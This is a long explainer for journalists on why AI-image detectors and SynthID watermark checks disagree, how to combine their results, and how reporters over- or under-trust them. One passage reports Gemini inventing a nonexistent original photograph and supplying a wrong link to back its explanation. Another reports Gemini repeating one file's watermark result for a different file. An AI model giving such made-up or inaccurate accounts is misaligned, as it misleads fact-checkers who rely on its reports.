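Hive and Sightengine flagged no authentic images, but they missed more heavily edited images than the other detectors did, whichever figure for Hive is correct. A reporter who chose Sightengine because it raised no false alarms would have accepted 10 of the 15 heavily edited images. But detectors with more false alarms didn't always catch more edits. ScamAI wrongly flagged six authentic images and still caught fewer heavy edits than AI or Not, which wrongly flagged one.

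On 35 of the 45 images, at least one detector disagreed with the others. One heavy edit added the words "No Kings" to a photograph of an Iranian missile. Three detectors flagged it and two accepted it.

The audit is too small to measure error rates precisely. Blachez and colleagues used the free or cheapest version of each tool and a single 50% threshold. Hive recommends a 90% threshold, which could only have lowered its catch rate or left it unchanged. The audit included no wholly generated pictures, so the ranking might be quite different for those.

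### Why do the results differ?

The detectors disagreed most about the light edits, mainly because the companies define AI manipulation differently. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that its model classifies a real image as manipulated if it detects any AI filter. Sightengine's founder said that its base model is meant to flag fully generated or heavily edited images, and that the company sells other models for lighter edits. If ScamAI flags a brightened photograph and Sightengine doesn't, both results may be correct by the companies' own definitions. A reporter can't determine from either result whether the edit changed what the photograph shows.

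Lightly altered pictures of this kind spread widely during the war. An AFP report in The Express Tribune (2026) describes authentic images that people had "enhanced" with AI. Some media outlets published one that showed a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The pilot appeared to have only four fingers on each hand.

Detectors can also rank pictures about equally well and still give opposite verdicts, because a standard threshold works poorly for some of them. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested five detection scores on 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them generated. For each score, they found the threshold with the largest gap between the share of fakes caught and the share of authentic faces wrongly flagged. That threshold was 0.06 for one score and 0.88 for another. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the first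 score caught half of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 1% of the authentic faces, while the second caught 99% and wrongly flagged about 40%. Many of the disagreements between these two scores therefore came from the threshold, which a reporter cannot tell from the labels alone.

Detectors can also disagree because they were trained on different data. Ju and colleagues' 2024 description of the DeepFake-o-meter lists the training data for its six image detectors. Two were trained only on images from ProGAN, an early generator, and another only on images from StyleGAN2. A fake from a third generator may resemble one of these training sets but not the other. The list also helps users judge agreement, since matching results from the two ProGAN detectors are weaker evidence than matching results from detectors trained on different data.

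Some detectors process different parts of a picture. Of those Yu and colleagues tested, Effort takes a 224-by-224-pixel square from the centre, without shrinking the picture first. B-Free takes five larger squares, one from the centre and one from each corner, and OmniAID shrinks the whole picture. If somebody adds smoke near the edge of a large photograph, Effort doesn't process the altered area.

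Two tools run on the same video may be testing different things. In June 2025 a clip spread in India in which the actor Shah Rukh Khan appeared to promote an investment app during a news programme. Fact-checkers at Factly, in Hyderabad, ran it through several detection tools and found that the voices were fabricated (Shaikh, 2025, *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes*). When a clip combines genuine footage with a cloned voice, a face detector may correctly find nothing wrong while an audio detector correctly flags the voice. The verifier should then describe the clip as real footage with a fake voice rather than average the two scores.

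### How much does a second result add?

A verifier who knows the detectors' error rates can calculate how much a second result adds. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of fakes and wrongly flag 10% of authentic pictures, and 10% of the pictures in an inbox are fake. By the base-rate formula, a flag from either detector alone means a 47% chance that the picture is fake.

The detectors' errors are independent if one detector's mistakes don't help predict the other's, both among fakes and among authentic pictures. In that case, both detectors flag 64% of the fakes (80% × 80%), but only 1% of the authentic pictures (10% × 10%). The table compares the results for 1,000 pictures with those from two detectors that always err together.

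| | Fakes | Authentic | Chance that the picture is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent errors** | | | |
| Both flag it | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Only one flags it | 32 | 162 | 16% |
| Neither flags it | 4 | 729 | 0.5% |
| **Detectors always err together** | | | |
| Both flag it | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Only one flags it | 0 | 0 | never happens |
| Neither flags it | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |

A second flag raises the chance that the flags are correct from 47% to 88% if the detectors' errors are independent. If the detectors always err together, the second flag adds no information, although two matching results look like confirmation.

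A split result raises the chance only from the original 10% to 16%. For two independent detectors with the same catch rate *s* and false positive rate *f*, a split multiplies the odds that the picture is fake by

*s*(1 − *s*) / *f*(1 − *f*)

In this example the factor is 0.16 / 0.09, or about 1.8. If the detectors miss fakes as often as they flag authentic pictures, the factor is 1, and a split doesn't change the odds that the picture is fake.

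When only one of two detectors flags a picture as fake, a verifier needs to know which one, because their error rates can differ widely. On the news pictures that Yu and colleagues collected, B-Free wrongly flagged 3% of authentic photographs and FakeVLM wrongly flagged half. If their errors were independent and 10% of pictures were fake, a picture flagged only by B-Free would have a 46% chance of being fake. One flagged only by FakeVLM would have a 9% chance, slightly lower than before either detector was run.

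### Do detectors make the same mistakes?

Ali (2026), of the Alan Turing Institute, measured the overlap directly in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*. The study used 2,000 pictures made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and posted on X in April 2026, and 2,000 older photographs from Flickr. Ali ran three free detectors on all 4,000 images, and Hive and OpenAI's watermark check on a subset of 400.

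For each pair of tools, Ali calculated how closely the sets of fakes they caught matched, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical sets. The highest value was 0.35, between Hive and one of the free detectors. In the worked example, an overlap of 0.35 among both fakes and authentic pictures would reduce the chance that a picture flagged by both tools is fake from 88% to 65%. If only one tool flagged the picture, the chance would still be 16%, because the overlap makes split results rarer among fakes and authentic pictures in the same proportion.

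Ali measured this overlap only for fakes, but how often detectors raise the same false alarm depends on their overlap on authentic photographs. I made a rough check using the published counts, in which two of the free detectors wrongly flagged 336 and 110 of the 2,000 photographs. If those mistakes had been independent, both detectors would have flagged about 18 of the same photographs, but they both flagged at least 32.

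Requiring two flags still greatly reduced false positives. In the subset of 400, at least one of the five tools flagged 28% of the authentic photographs, but two or more flagged only 2%.

| Flags required, out of five tools | Fakes caught | Authentic photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 98% | 28% |
| At least two | 91.5% | 2% |
| At least three | 69% | 0% |
| At least four | 17% | 0% |
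| All five | 0% | 0% |

Much of this improvement came from cancelling out the errors of two weak detectors, which produced all the false alarms. Hive alone caught 84% of the fakes and flagged none of the 200 authentic photographs. Ali didn't test whether raising one detector's threshold would have worked as well as requiring a second flag. The test was also easier than newsroom work in some ways. Half of the pictures were fake, all the fakes came from one generator, and the photographs dated from 2004 to early 2014, before phones began processing pictures as heavily as they do now.

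Misses overlapped much more on Yu and colleagues' pictures from news sites and social media. The eight general-purpose chatbot models they tested each missed 39% to 63% of the 600 fakes. If those misses had been independent, all eight models would have missed only one or two of the same fakes, but they all missed the same 89. At least 18 of the 24 detectors and chatbots tested classified the same 222 fakes as real.

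Detectors can miss the same fake even if they share no code or training data, because some fakes are harder to detect than others. A hard fake, such as a convincing picture of an invented tower near the Taipei 101 skyscraper, is likely to get past many tools at once. Near-unanimous "authentic" results are therefore weaker evidence than the number of tools suggests.

Combining different kinds of tools catches some fakes that one kind misses. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 45 of the 94 fakes that all ten research detectors missed, and B-Free caught 79 that Gemini missed. A newsroom that treated a picture as fake if either Gemini or B-Free flagged it would have caught 73% of the fakes, up from 60% with Gemini alone. Its false positive rate would have risen from 1.6% to between 3.1% and 4.7%. If 10% of the pictures it checked were fake, a flagged picture would have a 63% to 72% chance of being fake,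 compared with 81% with Gemini alone.

Most pairings were less successful. Yu and colleagues paired chatbots with research detectors and treated an image as fake if either tool flagged it. Compared with the chatbot alone, the typical pair caught 9.4 percentage points more fakes but wrongly flagged 9.0 points more real photographs. Only 35 of the 80 pairs did better overall than the chatbot alone when fakes and photographs were given equal weight.

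### What happens when a service combines the results?

A simple way to combine detectors is a majority vote. Suppose three independent detectors each catch 80% of fakes and wrongly flag 10% of authentic pictures. At the same 10% base rate, a picture that the majority flags as AI-generated has a 78% chance of being fake. But if two of the three websites run the same underlying model, their shared result always decides the vote, and the chance falls back to 47%. Users may not know this, because commercial services often don't disclose their models.

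Based on NewsGuard's counts, a majority vote among those five tools would have wrongly flagged at most one authentic image and caught at least 11 of the 15 heavy edits. Most of the tools did worse alone, but AI or Not caught all 15 and also wrongly flagged only one authentic image. A vote would still have been useful because a newsroom wouldn't have known in advance which tool would do best.

A majority vote among detectors can't settle a disagreement over what counts as "AI-generated". A vote would have given that label to at least nine of the 15 lightly edited images, because three of the five tools flag most cosmetic edits. If NewsGuard had tested two more tools like Sightengine, a vote on the same images might have had the opposite result.

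Some services train a second model to weigh the detectors' scores. Singh and colleagues built one that combined five scores from three detectors, and found that it did no better than the best single score. Each classified 94.7% of the 2,000 faces correctly. When they retrained the second model on faces from the same set, its accuracy rose to 98%, compared with about 97% for the best single score adjusted on the same data. On 80 screenshots, the combined score and every single score were indistinguishable from guessing. The accuracy on faces may also be too high, because the authentic and generated files used different compression settings, which could have revealed which were which.

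A combined score can also hide a technical failure. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted an image 4,096 pixels wide and three pixels high. Three of the five scores were missing, and the other two were 0.28 and 0.22, which both mean "probably authentic". The combined result was a 99.9% chance that the image was AI-generated. The second model had learned only from complete sets of scores, and it treated the missing ones almost as if they were strong evidence of a fake.

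Newsrooms rarely receive pictures three pixels high, but the team had accidentally found a similar problem when a software fault on Apple computers removed three of the five scores for every picture, without any error message. The same document received 100% on one run and 2% on another. Singh and colleagues recommend giving no verdict unless at least two detectors of different design have returned a score. This rule would have prevented the 99.9% result if the service had then averaged the two remaining scores.

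A service that shows each detector's result separately, as the DeepFake-o-meter does, makes such failures easier to notice. TrueMedia's *Tools* describes a platform that combines the analysis of several detectors and adds human verification. The human verifier needs to see each detector's result, and which results are missing, because a combined score of 60% could mean that every detector was unsure, or that some were confident the item was fake and others that it was real.

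### How do fact-checkers deal with conflicting results?

Many fact-checkers already avoid relying on one detector. Celine Samson, who leads online verification at the Philippine organisation VERA Files, has told her team to "never rely just on one tool to build your fact check" (VERA Files, 2025). iAfrica reports that NewsGuard uses Hive for a first assessment but doesn't rely on any single platform.

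The rule works best if "tool" includes more than detectors. A second detector may miss a fake for the same reason as the first, such as poor image quality. A reverse image search or a map can also be wrong, but rarely for that reason. Lead Stories' *Image Of Buildings On Fire Is NOT Real Photo Of Puerto Vallarta* (2026) concludes that generative AI produced the picture, citing Google and two online detectors. If Google checked for its own watermark, its finding adds more evidence than a third detector of the same type would.

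Public detectors disagreed about a picture of President López Obrador and the trafficker El Chapo. Journalists in Mexico had an unusual advantage because they could compare two versions of the picture. anlen argues that the conflicting results were worse than no answer because they added to public confusion. Neither anlen's account nor the one by anlen and Wojciak names the detectors or gives their scores, so readers can't tell from the case which public tool to prefer.

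A verifier with two versions can also run checks that don't depend on a detector. Laying one version over the other shows where somebody made the edit, and the dates of the earliest copies the verifier can find may show which version came first.

Even the experts of WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force got conflicting results from their tools on the picture of the wounded Ukrainian soldier, which pro-Russian accounts had used to link the Ukrainian army to Nazism. The experts' manual checks established that the photograph was authentic, anlen and Wojciak report. According to the headline of the Associated Press fact-check they cite, posts misrepresented a photograph of a soldier balancing on his prosthetic limbs.

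So the photograph was real, but the story attached to it was false. The conflicting results may even have helped, because the analysts then had to investigate who was sharing the picture.

Experts sometimes have to overrule their own software. In another case, the Force examined a recording of Ghana's president from before a general election, and its experts recognised that their detector's flag was a false positive, anlen and Wojciak report. A newsroom without such experts can ask for outside help. In India, the public can send suspicious audio and video to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit through WhatsApp, according to the World Economic Forum (2024).

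### When does "use several tools" make errors more likely?

The advice to use several tools fails when a reporter stops at the first result that fits what they already believe, because with enough detectors they will probably find one. If five independent detectors each wrongly flag 10% of authentic pictures, there is a 41% chance that at least one will flag an authentic picture. If each detector catches 80% of fakes, there is a 67% chance that at least one will label a fake as authentic.

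NewsGuard's results were similar. By choosing which detector to cite for each image, someone could have supported a claim that at least six of the 15 authentic images were fake, or defended at least ten of the 15 heavily edited ones.

This also misleads colleagues who hear only part of the result. Suppose an editor hears that "a detector flagged it" about a picture from an inbox where 10% of pictures are fake. If the reporter ran one detector, the chance that the picture is fake is 47%. If the reporter was prepared to try five independent detectors and stop at the first flag, the chance is 21%. The editor hears the same report in both cases, so they need to know how many detectors the reporter was prepared to try.

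If the reporter runs all five and only one raises a flag, the calculation gives a chance of about 0.2%. Dismissing every lone flag on that basis would be a mistake, because real detectors share blind spots. On 117 of the 600 fakes that Yu and colleagues collected, exactly one of the ten research detectors raised a flag. A lone flag deserves attention if the tool was built for the suspected kind of manipulation and the others were not. For instance, if an audio detector flags a cloned voice, clean results from four face detectors are no reason to ignore it.

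A newsroom can limit this kind of selection by choosing its detectors and thresholds before anyone has formed an opinion about the picture. Staff then run the whole set every time and record every result, including files that a tool rejected. Before running the detectors, they should also write down how likely the picture seems to be fake, and why. If the detectors disagree, that estimate should hardly change, and looking for the original upload is more useful than trying another detector.

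## Can a watermark check settle a case?

When detectors disagree, a watermark check can add a different kind of evidence. Finding a watermark can settle whether somebody used AI, but not how much of the picture is artificial or whether its caption is true. The verifier learns little if the check finds nothing.

### How does a watermark check differ from a detector?

Detectors rely on traces that generators leave by accident. With Google's SynthID, the generator deliberately embeds a watermark, a pattern people can't see or hear, in an image's pixels or a recording's sound. A separate program, the watermark reader, searches the file for that pattern. Smooth skin or heavy phone processing shouldn't affect the result, and a realistic fake should be as easy to identify as a crude one.

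The watermark can be too damaged to read. OpenAI, which also uses SynthID, warns that heavy cropping or compression can make the watermark undetectable. The EBU found that Google's check missed an AI-generated image that had been photographed on a screen. Some people have also built tools that they say remove the watermark.

A damaged pattern matches only partially, so a watermark reader needs a threshold too. A strict threshold can miss many watermarks. In OpenAI's figures for textGrain, its separate watermark for text, a check with false positives held to 1% detected 69.0% of watermarked Spanish passages but only 42.2% of Romanian ones. That was before OpenAI strengthened the signal for languages where detection was weaker. The rates for pictures may be very different.

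Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 incoming pictures are AI-generated, but only 40 of those have a readable watermark. The other 60 came from companies that don't take part in watermarking, or lost their watermark before they arrived. The watermark reader also wrongly reports a watermark in one authentic picture.

| | Signal found | No signal found | Total |
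|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Authentic | 1 | 899 | 900 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Before the check, each picture had a 10% chance of being AI-generated. Finding a watermark raises that chance to 98%, while finding none lowers it only to about 6%. If 95% of the fakes had a readable watermark, finding none would lower the chance to about 0.6%. How much a clean result lowers the chance therefore depends largely on how many generators add watermarks that the check can read.

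### Which companies take part, and since when?

Google's free public website, SynthID Detector, covers images, video and audio made with AI tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). Users have to sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account.

The list of Google's partners is slightly longer than the list of companies the detector covers. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, also named ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, as a partner in July. ElevenLabs was not among the companies Constantin listed in October, so a clean result may not rule it out as the source of a suspicious voice recording.

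Some press accounts confuse the watermark's launch with the detector's. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* dates SynthID to Google's 2025 developer conference, but Google had been adding the watermark since 2023. The table draws on Constantin; Novak's *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (2026); and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

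| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Google starts adding SynthID to images from its own generators |
| May 2025 | Google offers an early detector to journalists, media professionals and researchers |
| End of 2025 | Google adds a SynthID check to its chatbot, Gemini |
| 19 May 2026 | OpenAI announces SynthID for its images and opens its own checking tool |
| 31 July 2026 | OpenAI announces SynthID for audio |
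| 7 October 2026 | Google opens its detector to everyone |

These dates affect what a clean result means. A Google image from 2024 may carry a watermark, even though most people had no way to check for it then. The OpenAI pictures that Ali collected from X in April 2026 predate OpenAI's announcement, so a clean SynthID result on one of them would be almost no evidence that it was authentic.

Novak tried the public detector on a picture from Grok, whose maker is not a partner. The picture showed Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. The detector correctly found no SynthID and rated a partner's AI an "unlikely" source. The result included a warning that AI from a company outside the partnership might have made the picture. Novak expects plenty of people to see that there is no watermark and conclude that such a picture is real.

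OpenAI's tool checks a file for a SynthID watermark and for Content Credentials, a signed record attached to the file, and the two results can differ. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, gives a sample response in which the check detects OpenAI's credentials in an image but no SynthID. A verifier who looked only at the SynthID result would miss good evidence that OpenAI's tools generated the image.

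### How did the check work on the McConnell picture?

In July 2026, a picture that appeared to show Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, spread on Reddit and X. It was believable because McConnell had gone into hospital after an emergency call on 14 June and had largely stayed out of public view since. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture and concluded that it was AI-generated, The Next Web reports. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* dates the finding to 8 July. The watermark had survived screenshots on several platforms, although screenshots usually destroy any attached credentials.

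The picture came from an OpenAI tool, although headlines credited Google. For Lead Stories' own check, *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (2026), Payne ran the picture through OpenAI's checking tool, which found the watermark. OpenAI had announced its use of SynthID only seven weeks before the X post Payne checked, so the same fake made in the spring might have had no watermark.

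The choice of tool also mattered. At the time, Gemini could recognise only content from Google's own AI tools, according to the Google help page Schenk quotes in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*. A fact-checker who used only Gemini to check the McConnell picture could have missed its SynthID watermark.

Payne also noticed that the tubes in the picture merged without connecting to anything, the skin looked waxy, and the monitors behind the bed had distorted shapes. Payne then searched Google News and Yahoo News and found no credible report that McConnell was on life support. The missing reports are fairly weak evidence, since a family can keep a medical crisis private. The visual flaws are more useful because they appear all over the scene, which makes it unlikely that someone made a small AI edit to a real hospital photograph. The watermark alone could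 not rule that out.

Fact-checkers had the opposite problem a few days later, when McConnell's office released a real photograph on 12 July and people on X called it AI-generated or claimed it was from 2023. A check that found no watermark could not have proved them wrong. In *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, Thompson (2026) matched the layout of a newspaper in the photograph to that day's *Washington Post* sports section. Forensic experts consulted for *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (McCullough, 2026) found no evidence of AI generation. The newspaper is particularly strong evidence against the 2023 claim, because nobody could have photographed that page three years earlier.

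Snopes (2026) told its members in August that SynthID appears in practically all of its stories debunking fake images because the tool is convenient. Snopes doesn't recommend using it as a sole source.

### Why did Gemini give three answers about a White House picture?

People who check for a SynthID watermark through Gemini see only the chatbot's answer, so they can't easily tell whether a mistake came from the watermark reader or from the chatbot's report of the result.

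In January 2026, the White House's X account posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene, with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* describes how reporters uploaded three files to Gemini and asked whether SynthID had detected Google's AI. The files were the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version.

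Gemini's first answer was that Google AI had likely generated or modified all or part of the first two files, and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on that answer. A few hours later, Google's press office said it could not reproduce the result, so the reporters tried again. The second answer called the White House picture "an authentic photograph" and did not mention SynthID. Less than an hour later, a third answer cited SynthID and stated that Google AI had not made the picture.

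The mistake in the second answer came from the chatbot, Gemini. The answer contained no watermark result, although the reporters had asked for one by name, and it described Levy Armstrong as "stoic" when they had asked about the picture of her crying. Gemini may not have run the check.

The contradiction between the first and third answers is harder to explain, because both cited SynthID. The watermark reader may have given two different results, or Gemini may have misreported one of them. According to the first answer, markers in the files showed that AI had been used "to alter the subject's appearance". A watermark can't show what an edit changed, so Gemini must have got that detail another way, perhaps by comparing the three pictures. It may have inferred the use of Google's AI in the same way.

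Google's failure to reproduce the first result makes it somewhat more likely that the first result was the wrong one. But the company never explained the discrepancy, and The Intercept had no other easy way to test the file. Google repeatedly asked for the exact wording of the reporters' first question, which they had not saved. A newsroom that relies on a chatbot's check should keep the question, the full answer and the file.

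None of this cast doubt on the finding that somebody had altered the picture. Comparing it with Noem's version showed the difference, Levy Armstrong's lawyer had been at the arrest and said she was not crying, and the White House did not dispute the alteration. Only the claim that Google's AI was responsible depended on the watermark.

### How did Lead Stories find the fault in Gemini?

Six months later, Schenk, a co-founder of Lead Stories, received conflicting SynthID results for one video and set up a test to find out why. The test used four files of known origin: a picture of a confused robot created by Gemini, a short video Gemini animated from that picture, a real photograph and a real video of a person.

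Schenk then opened four chats with Gemini, uploaded one file to each and asked whether it had a SynthID watermark. Schenk next uploaded a second file of the opposite kind to each chat and asked again. Every time, Gemini repeated its conclusion about the first file.

| Chat | First file | Second file | Error on the second file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real photograph | AI picture | Missed the watermark |
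| 2 | AI picture | Real photograph | Reported a watermark that wasn't there |
| 3 | AI video | Real video | Reported a watermark that wasn't there |
| 4 | Real video | AI video | Missed the watermark |

Gemini answered correctly about each file when it came first in a chat, but incorrectly when the same file came second in another chat. The errors therefore came from how Gemini handled the check within a chat, not from files that were too damaged or unusual for the watermark reader.

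Before each answer, the screen briefly showed that Gemini was contacting a verification tool, so users had good reason to think it had checked the new file. Schenk suspects that Gemini mixed up the results between calling the tool and writing its reply. An outsider can't tell whether the second file reached the watermark reader. Other Lead Stories staff reproduced the fault with different files, and it also occurred when a picture without a watermark came before a watermarked video.

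Schenk advised people to start a new chat for every item. On 16 July 2026, Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this. Results from before the fix may be wrong if a fact-checker tested several files in one chat, so it would be sensible to rerun any that a published story relied on.

This fault can't fully explain what happened to The Intercept. Gemini's first answer gave different results for different files in the same chat, so it wasn't repeating one result. The third answer might have been a repeat, but only if the reporters had asked for it in a chat that began with a clean file.

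A newsroom can easily look for such problems by keeping one picture that certainly has a watermark and one that certainly doesn't, and running both whenever it tries a new tool or gets a surprising result. It should run them in the same chat, in both orders, because testing each file in a new chat would have missed this fault.

### Why did Google's detector flag five politicians' pictures?

A standalone website avoids the risk of a chatbot confusing two conversations or adding its own interpretation, but it can still give a wrong result. Two weeks after Google opened its public detector, Full Fact (2026) reported that it had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

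Full Fact attributes the labels to the detector and not to Gemini, which leaves two main explanations. The detector may have mistaken ordinary picture data for Google's watermark. Alternatively, the watermark may have been real because an assistant or a photo app had made a small AI edit that the politician didn't know about. In the second case, the label could be correct and the politician honest.

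Google's change to the tool suggests that Google was responsible for at least part of the problem, but it doesn't prove that all five pictures were free of AI edits. Full Fact called them "apparently real" in its headline. A politician's denial is also limited evidence, since someone who had used AI might have a reason to hide it.

To separate these explanations, a verifier could ask for the original camera file and run both it and the posted version through the detector. If only the posted version triggers the label, the next step is to find out which apps handled the picture in between. If the original triggers it too, the cause may be a phone feature or a mistake by the watermark reader, and the verifier would need Google's help to tell which.

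Five wrong labels could appear even if false positives are rare. Google's SynthID checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome handle more than a million requests a day, according to Constantin. If 900,000 of those were for files without a watermark, and the watermark reader were wrong once in every 10,000 checks, it would produce 90 false positives a day. This matters to newsrooms because pictures of public figures attract many doubters, who may each run a check and share only the surprising results.

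### What does "made or edited with AI" leave open?

When Google's check finds a watermark, the standard result is that the media "was made or edited with Google AI". The wording is vague because the watermark shows that a tool processed the file, but not what the user asked it to do. According to OpenAI's help page, the company's watermark doesn't show whether the model edited something a user uploaded, or how much of the result the model made. Someone may also have changed the file after the AI tool produced it.

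A small edit can completely change a picture's meaning. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* describes altered versions of real photographs that another Reform UK MP, Lee Anderson, had posted. In one, somebody had changed the ethnicity of some of the supporters behind the MP and rewritten a sign to mock the party's voters. Brightening a whole photograph, by contrast, may change every pixel without misleading anyone. A watermark check could give the same result for both edits if a participating AI tool made them.

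This ambiguity could mislead verifiers more often than errors by the watermark reader do. Suppose that 18 of the 900 authentic pictures in the earlier example had been edited with an AI tool, only to improve the lighting. The check would then report a watermark in 59 pictures, of which 40 are AI-generated, 18 are the edited pictures, and one is a mistake by the reader. The chance that a flagged picture is AI-generated would fall from 98% to 68%. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could also make a trivial edit with an AI tool and circulate the watermarked copy.

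A chatbot that correctly flags an image may also invent an explanation for it. Novak used Gemini to generate another picture of Trump, Paxton and Grimace, then uploaded it to Gemini, which correctly identified it as AI-generated or edited. Its answer also described a supposed original photograph, taken in March 2024 at a Florida golf club, that showed the two men without the mascot. Novak could not find this photograph. When asked for it, Gemini supplied a link to a picture of the men shaking hands. A fact-checker who trusted the whole answer would have reported that a fully generated scene was a real meeting with the mascot edited in.

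Verifiers can often settle a claim about a picture without knowing how much AI contributed to it. In May 2026 a picture of an enormous crowd spread with the claim that it showed that month's Unite the Kingdom march. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* (2026) reports that the picture contained a SynthID watermark and had been online since at least February. The watermark did not show whether AI had invented the crowd or retouched a real one. Either way, the earlier date disproved both the claim about the march and a rival claim that the picture showed a Shakira concert in Brazil on 2 May.

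## When do journalists trust a detector too much or too little?

A person still has to decide how much weight to give the result of a detector or watermark check. Experiments suggest that people accept results that match their first impression, resist those that contradict it, and are poor at telling which are correct. Most of this evidence comes from studies of the public. The few studies of journalists are small, and suggest that journalists check more carefully than the public but make some of the same mistakes.

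### What counts as too much trust, or too little?

Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

| | Person accepts the result | Person rejects the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Tool is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Trusting a detector too much or too little can lead a reporter to publish a fake. The reporter might believe a detector that wrongly labelled the fake authentic, or dismiss one that correctly flagged it.

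The table classifies each decision by its outcome, which can be unfair to the person who made it. If a detector is right about 95% of one kind of picture, a reporter with no other evidence should accept its result, even though the table will classify one in 20 of those decisions as over-reliance. Researchers therefore need to examine many decisions to see whether people accept correct results more often than wrong ones. They also need to know what people thought beforehand, because a reporter who already believed that a video was fake may agree with a flag without having relied on it.

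Automation bias and confirmation bias can both affect whether a reporter accepts a detector's result. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's answer more weight than its reliability warrants, and confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. When the result matches the reporter's first impression, both biases make the reporter more likely to accept it. When the result contradicts that impression, automation bias still makes acceptance more likely, but confirmation bias makes it less likely.

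### What did journalists do in "Dungeons & Deepfakes"?

Saniat Sohrawardi, Y. Kelly Wu and Matthew Wright of the Rochester Institute of Technology and Andrea Hickerson of the University of Mississippi built a role-playing game to watch how journalists use a detector. In the game, modelled on Dungeons & Dragons, each choice has consequences. Twenty-four US journalists worked through breaking news scenarios, choosing how to check videos and whether to publish (University of Mississippi, *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists*, 2024). They could use DeFake, a detector the researchers had made for journalists.

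Scott Morgan, a radio reporter, was the first journalist to try an early version, during the 2020 US election campaign. In his account for South Carolina Public Radio, *Deepfakes: How One Reporter Fared*, the player is an editor at a large news agency. A colleague points out a post on Elon Musk's verified account, with a video, announcing that Musk is stepping down as head of Tesla. Morgan tried to call Musk but had no number. He reached nobody useful at Tesla's front office, and a contact inside the company knew nothing about changes at the top. The supposed successor's account had only one post.

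Three buttons stayed on the screen throughout: publish the story as real, publish it as fake, or publish nothing. The announcement reached 3,000 views in 15 minutes. Morgan held the story back but told readers that the claim was unverified. The same account then posted that a hacker was responsible, and Tesla's shares fell by 5%. Morgan decided to report the hack without reaching Musk or anyone at Tesla who could confirm it. The report was correct, but Morgan was uneasy because it had been "a good guess".

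Morgan used DeFake in two later scenarios, one with a video of Anthony Fauci, then a leading US government adviser on COVID-19, and one with a video of a former manager of Joe Biden's campaign. The tool rated both videos as probably fake. Morgan already found the circumstances suspicious, and both videos were fake, so Morgan's reliance on the tool was appropriate. But if DeFake had been wrong, Morgan would have had little reason to notice, because the result matched those suspicions.

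In the full study, a few of the 24 journalists relied too much on the detector, especially when its result matched their initial impression, according to the University of Mississippi. But journalists turned to ordinary methods first, such as contacting established sources, and checked videos more thoroughly when the story could have a large social or political impact.

Journalists can give a detector a lot of weight even when they use it late. The journalists tended to turn to it after they ran into barriers, such as a lack of time. By then they may have no other evidence to contradict a wrong result, so that result can decide the matter. A journalist who runs a detector first and then reaches three witnesses is more likely to notice if the detector was wrong.

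The university doesn't say how many journalists "a few" means. If it was three of the 24, the true share among US journalists could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%, even if the researchers had picked the 24 at random. The study is good evidence that working journalists can over-rely on a detector, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how many do.

Sohrawardi also ran the game with journalists in Bangladesh. Across the two countries, time pressure, the impact of the story and explicit suspicion about a video affected how journalists used the tool, and journalists showed both automation bias and confirmation bias. The Bangladesh sessions make it less likely that these biases are peculiar to US newsrooms, although the game and the detector came from the same research project in both countries.

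### How do deadlines and suspicion affect the use of a detector?

Reporters on a deadline lose the slow kinds of evidence first. Reaching a witness may take a day, while a detector returns a score in minutes, so the score makes up a larger share of what the reporter knows as publication approaches. In Morgan's game, waiting also did visible harm, because the false claim kept spreading. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on automation as a reason to expect people under time pressure to default to a machine's suggestion.

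Suspicion affects whether people look for signs of a fake. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports that people who watched videos without being told to look for deepfakes identified them 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. In an earlier experiment, people who knew they were looking for deepfakes were right 66% of the time. The two studies differed in other ways, so suspicion may not explain the whole 15-point gap.

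Morgan admitted that it was easier to doubt the videos in a game about deepfakes, when every scenario was likely to contain a trick, and wrote that Sohrawardi might adjust the questions so that later players would spot red flags less quickly. In a newsroom, the more common failure may be that nobody thinks to run a detector because the video looks ordinary. The two-by-two table omits this mistake because there is no result to accept or reject, and a scenario that offers a detector in a suspicious situation can't show how often it happens.

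### How much should a matching first impression count?

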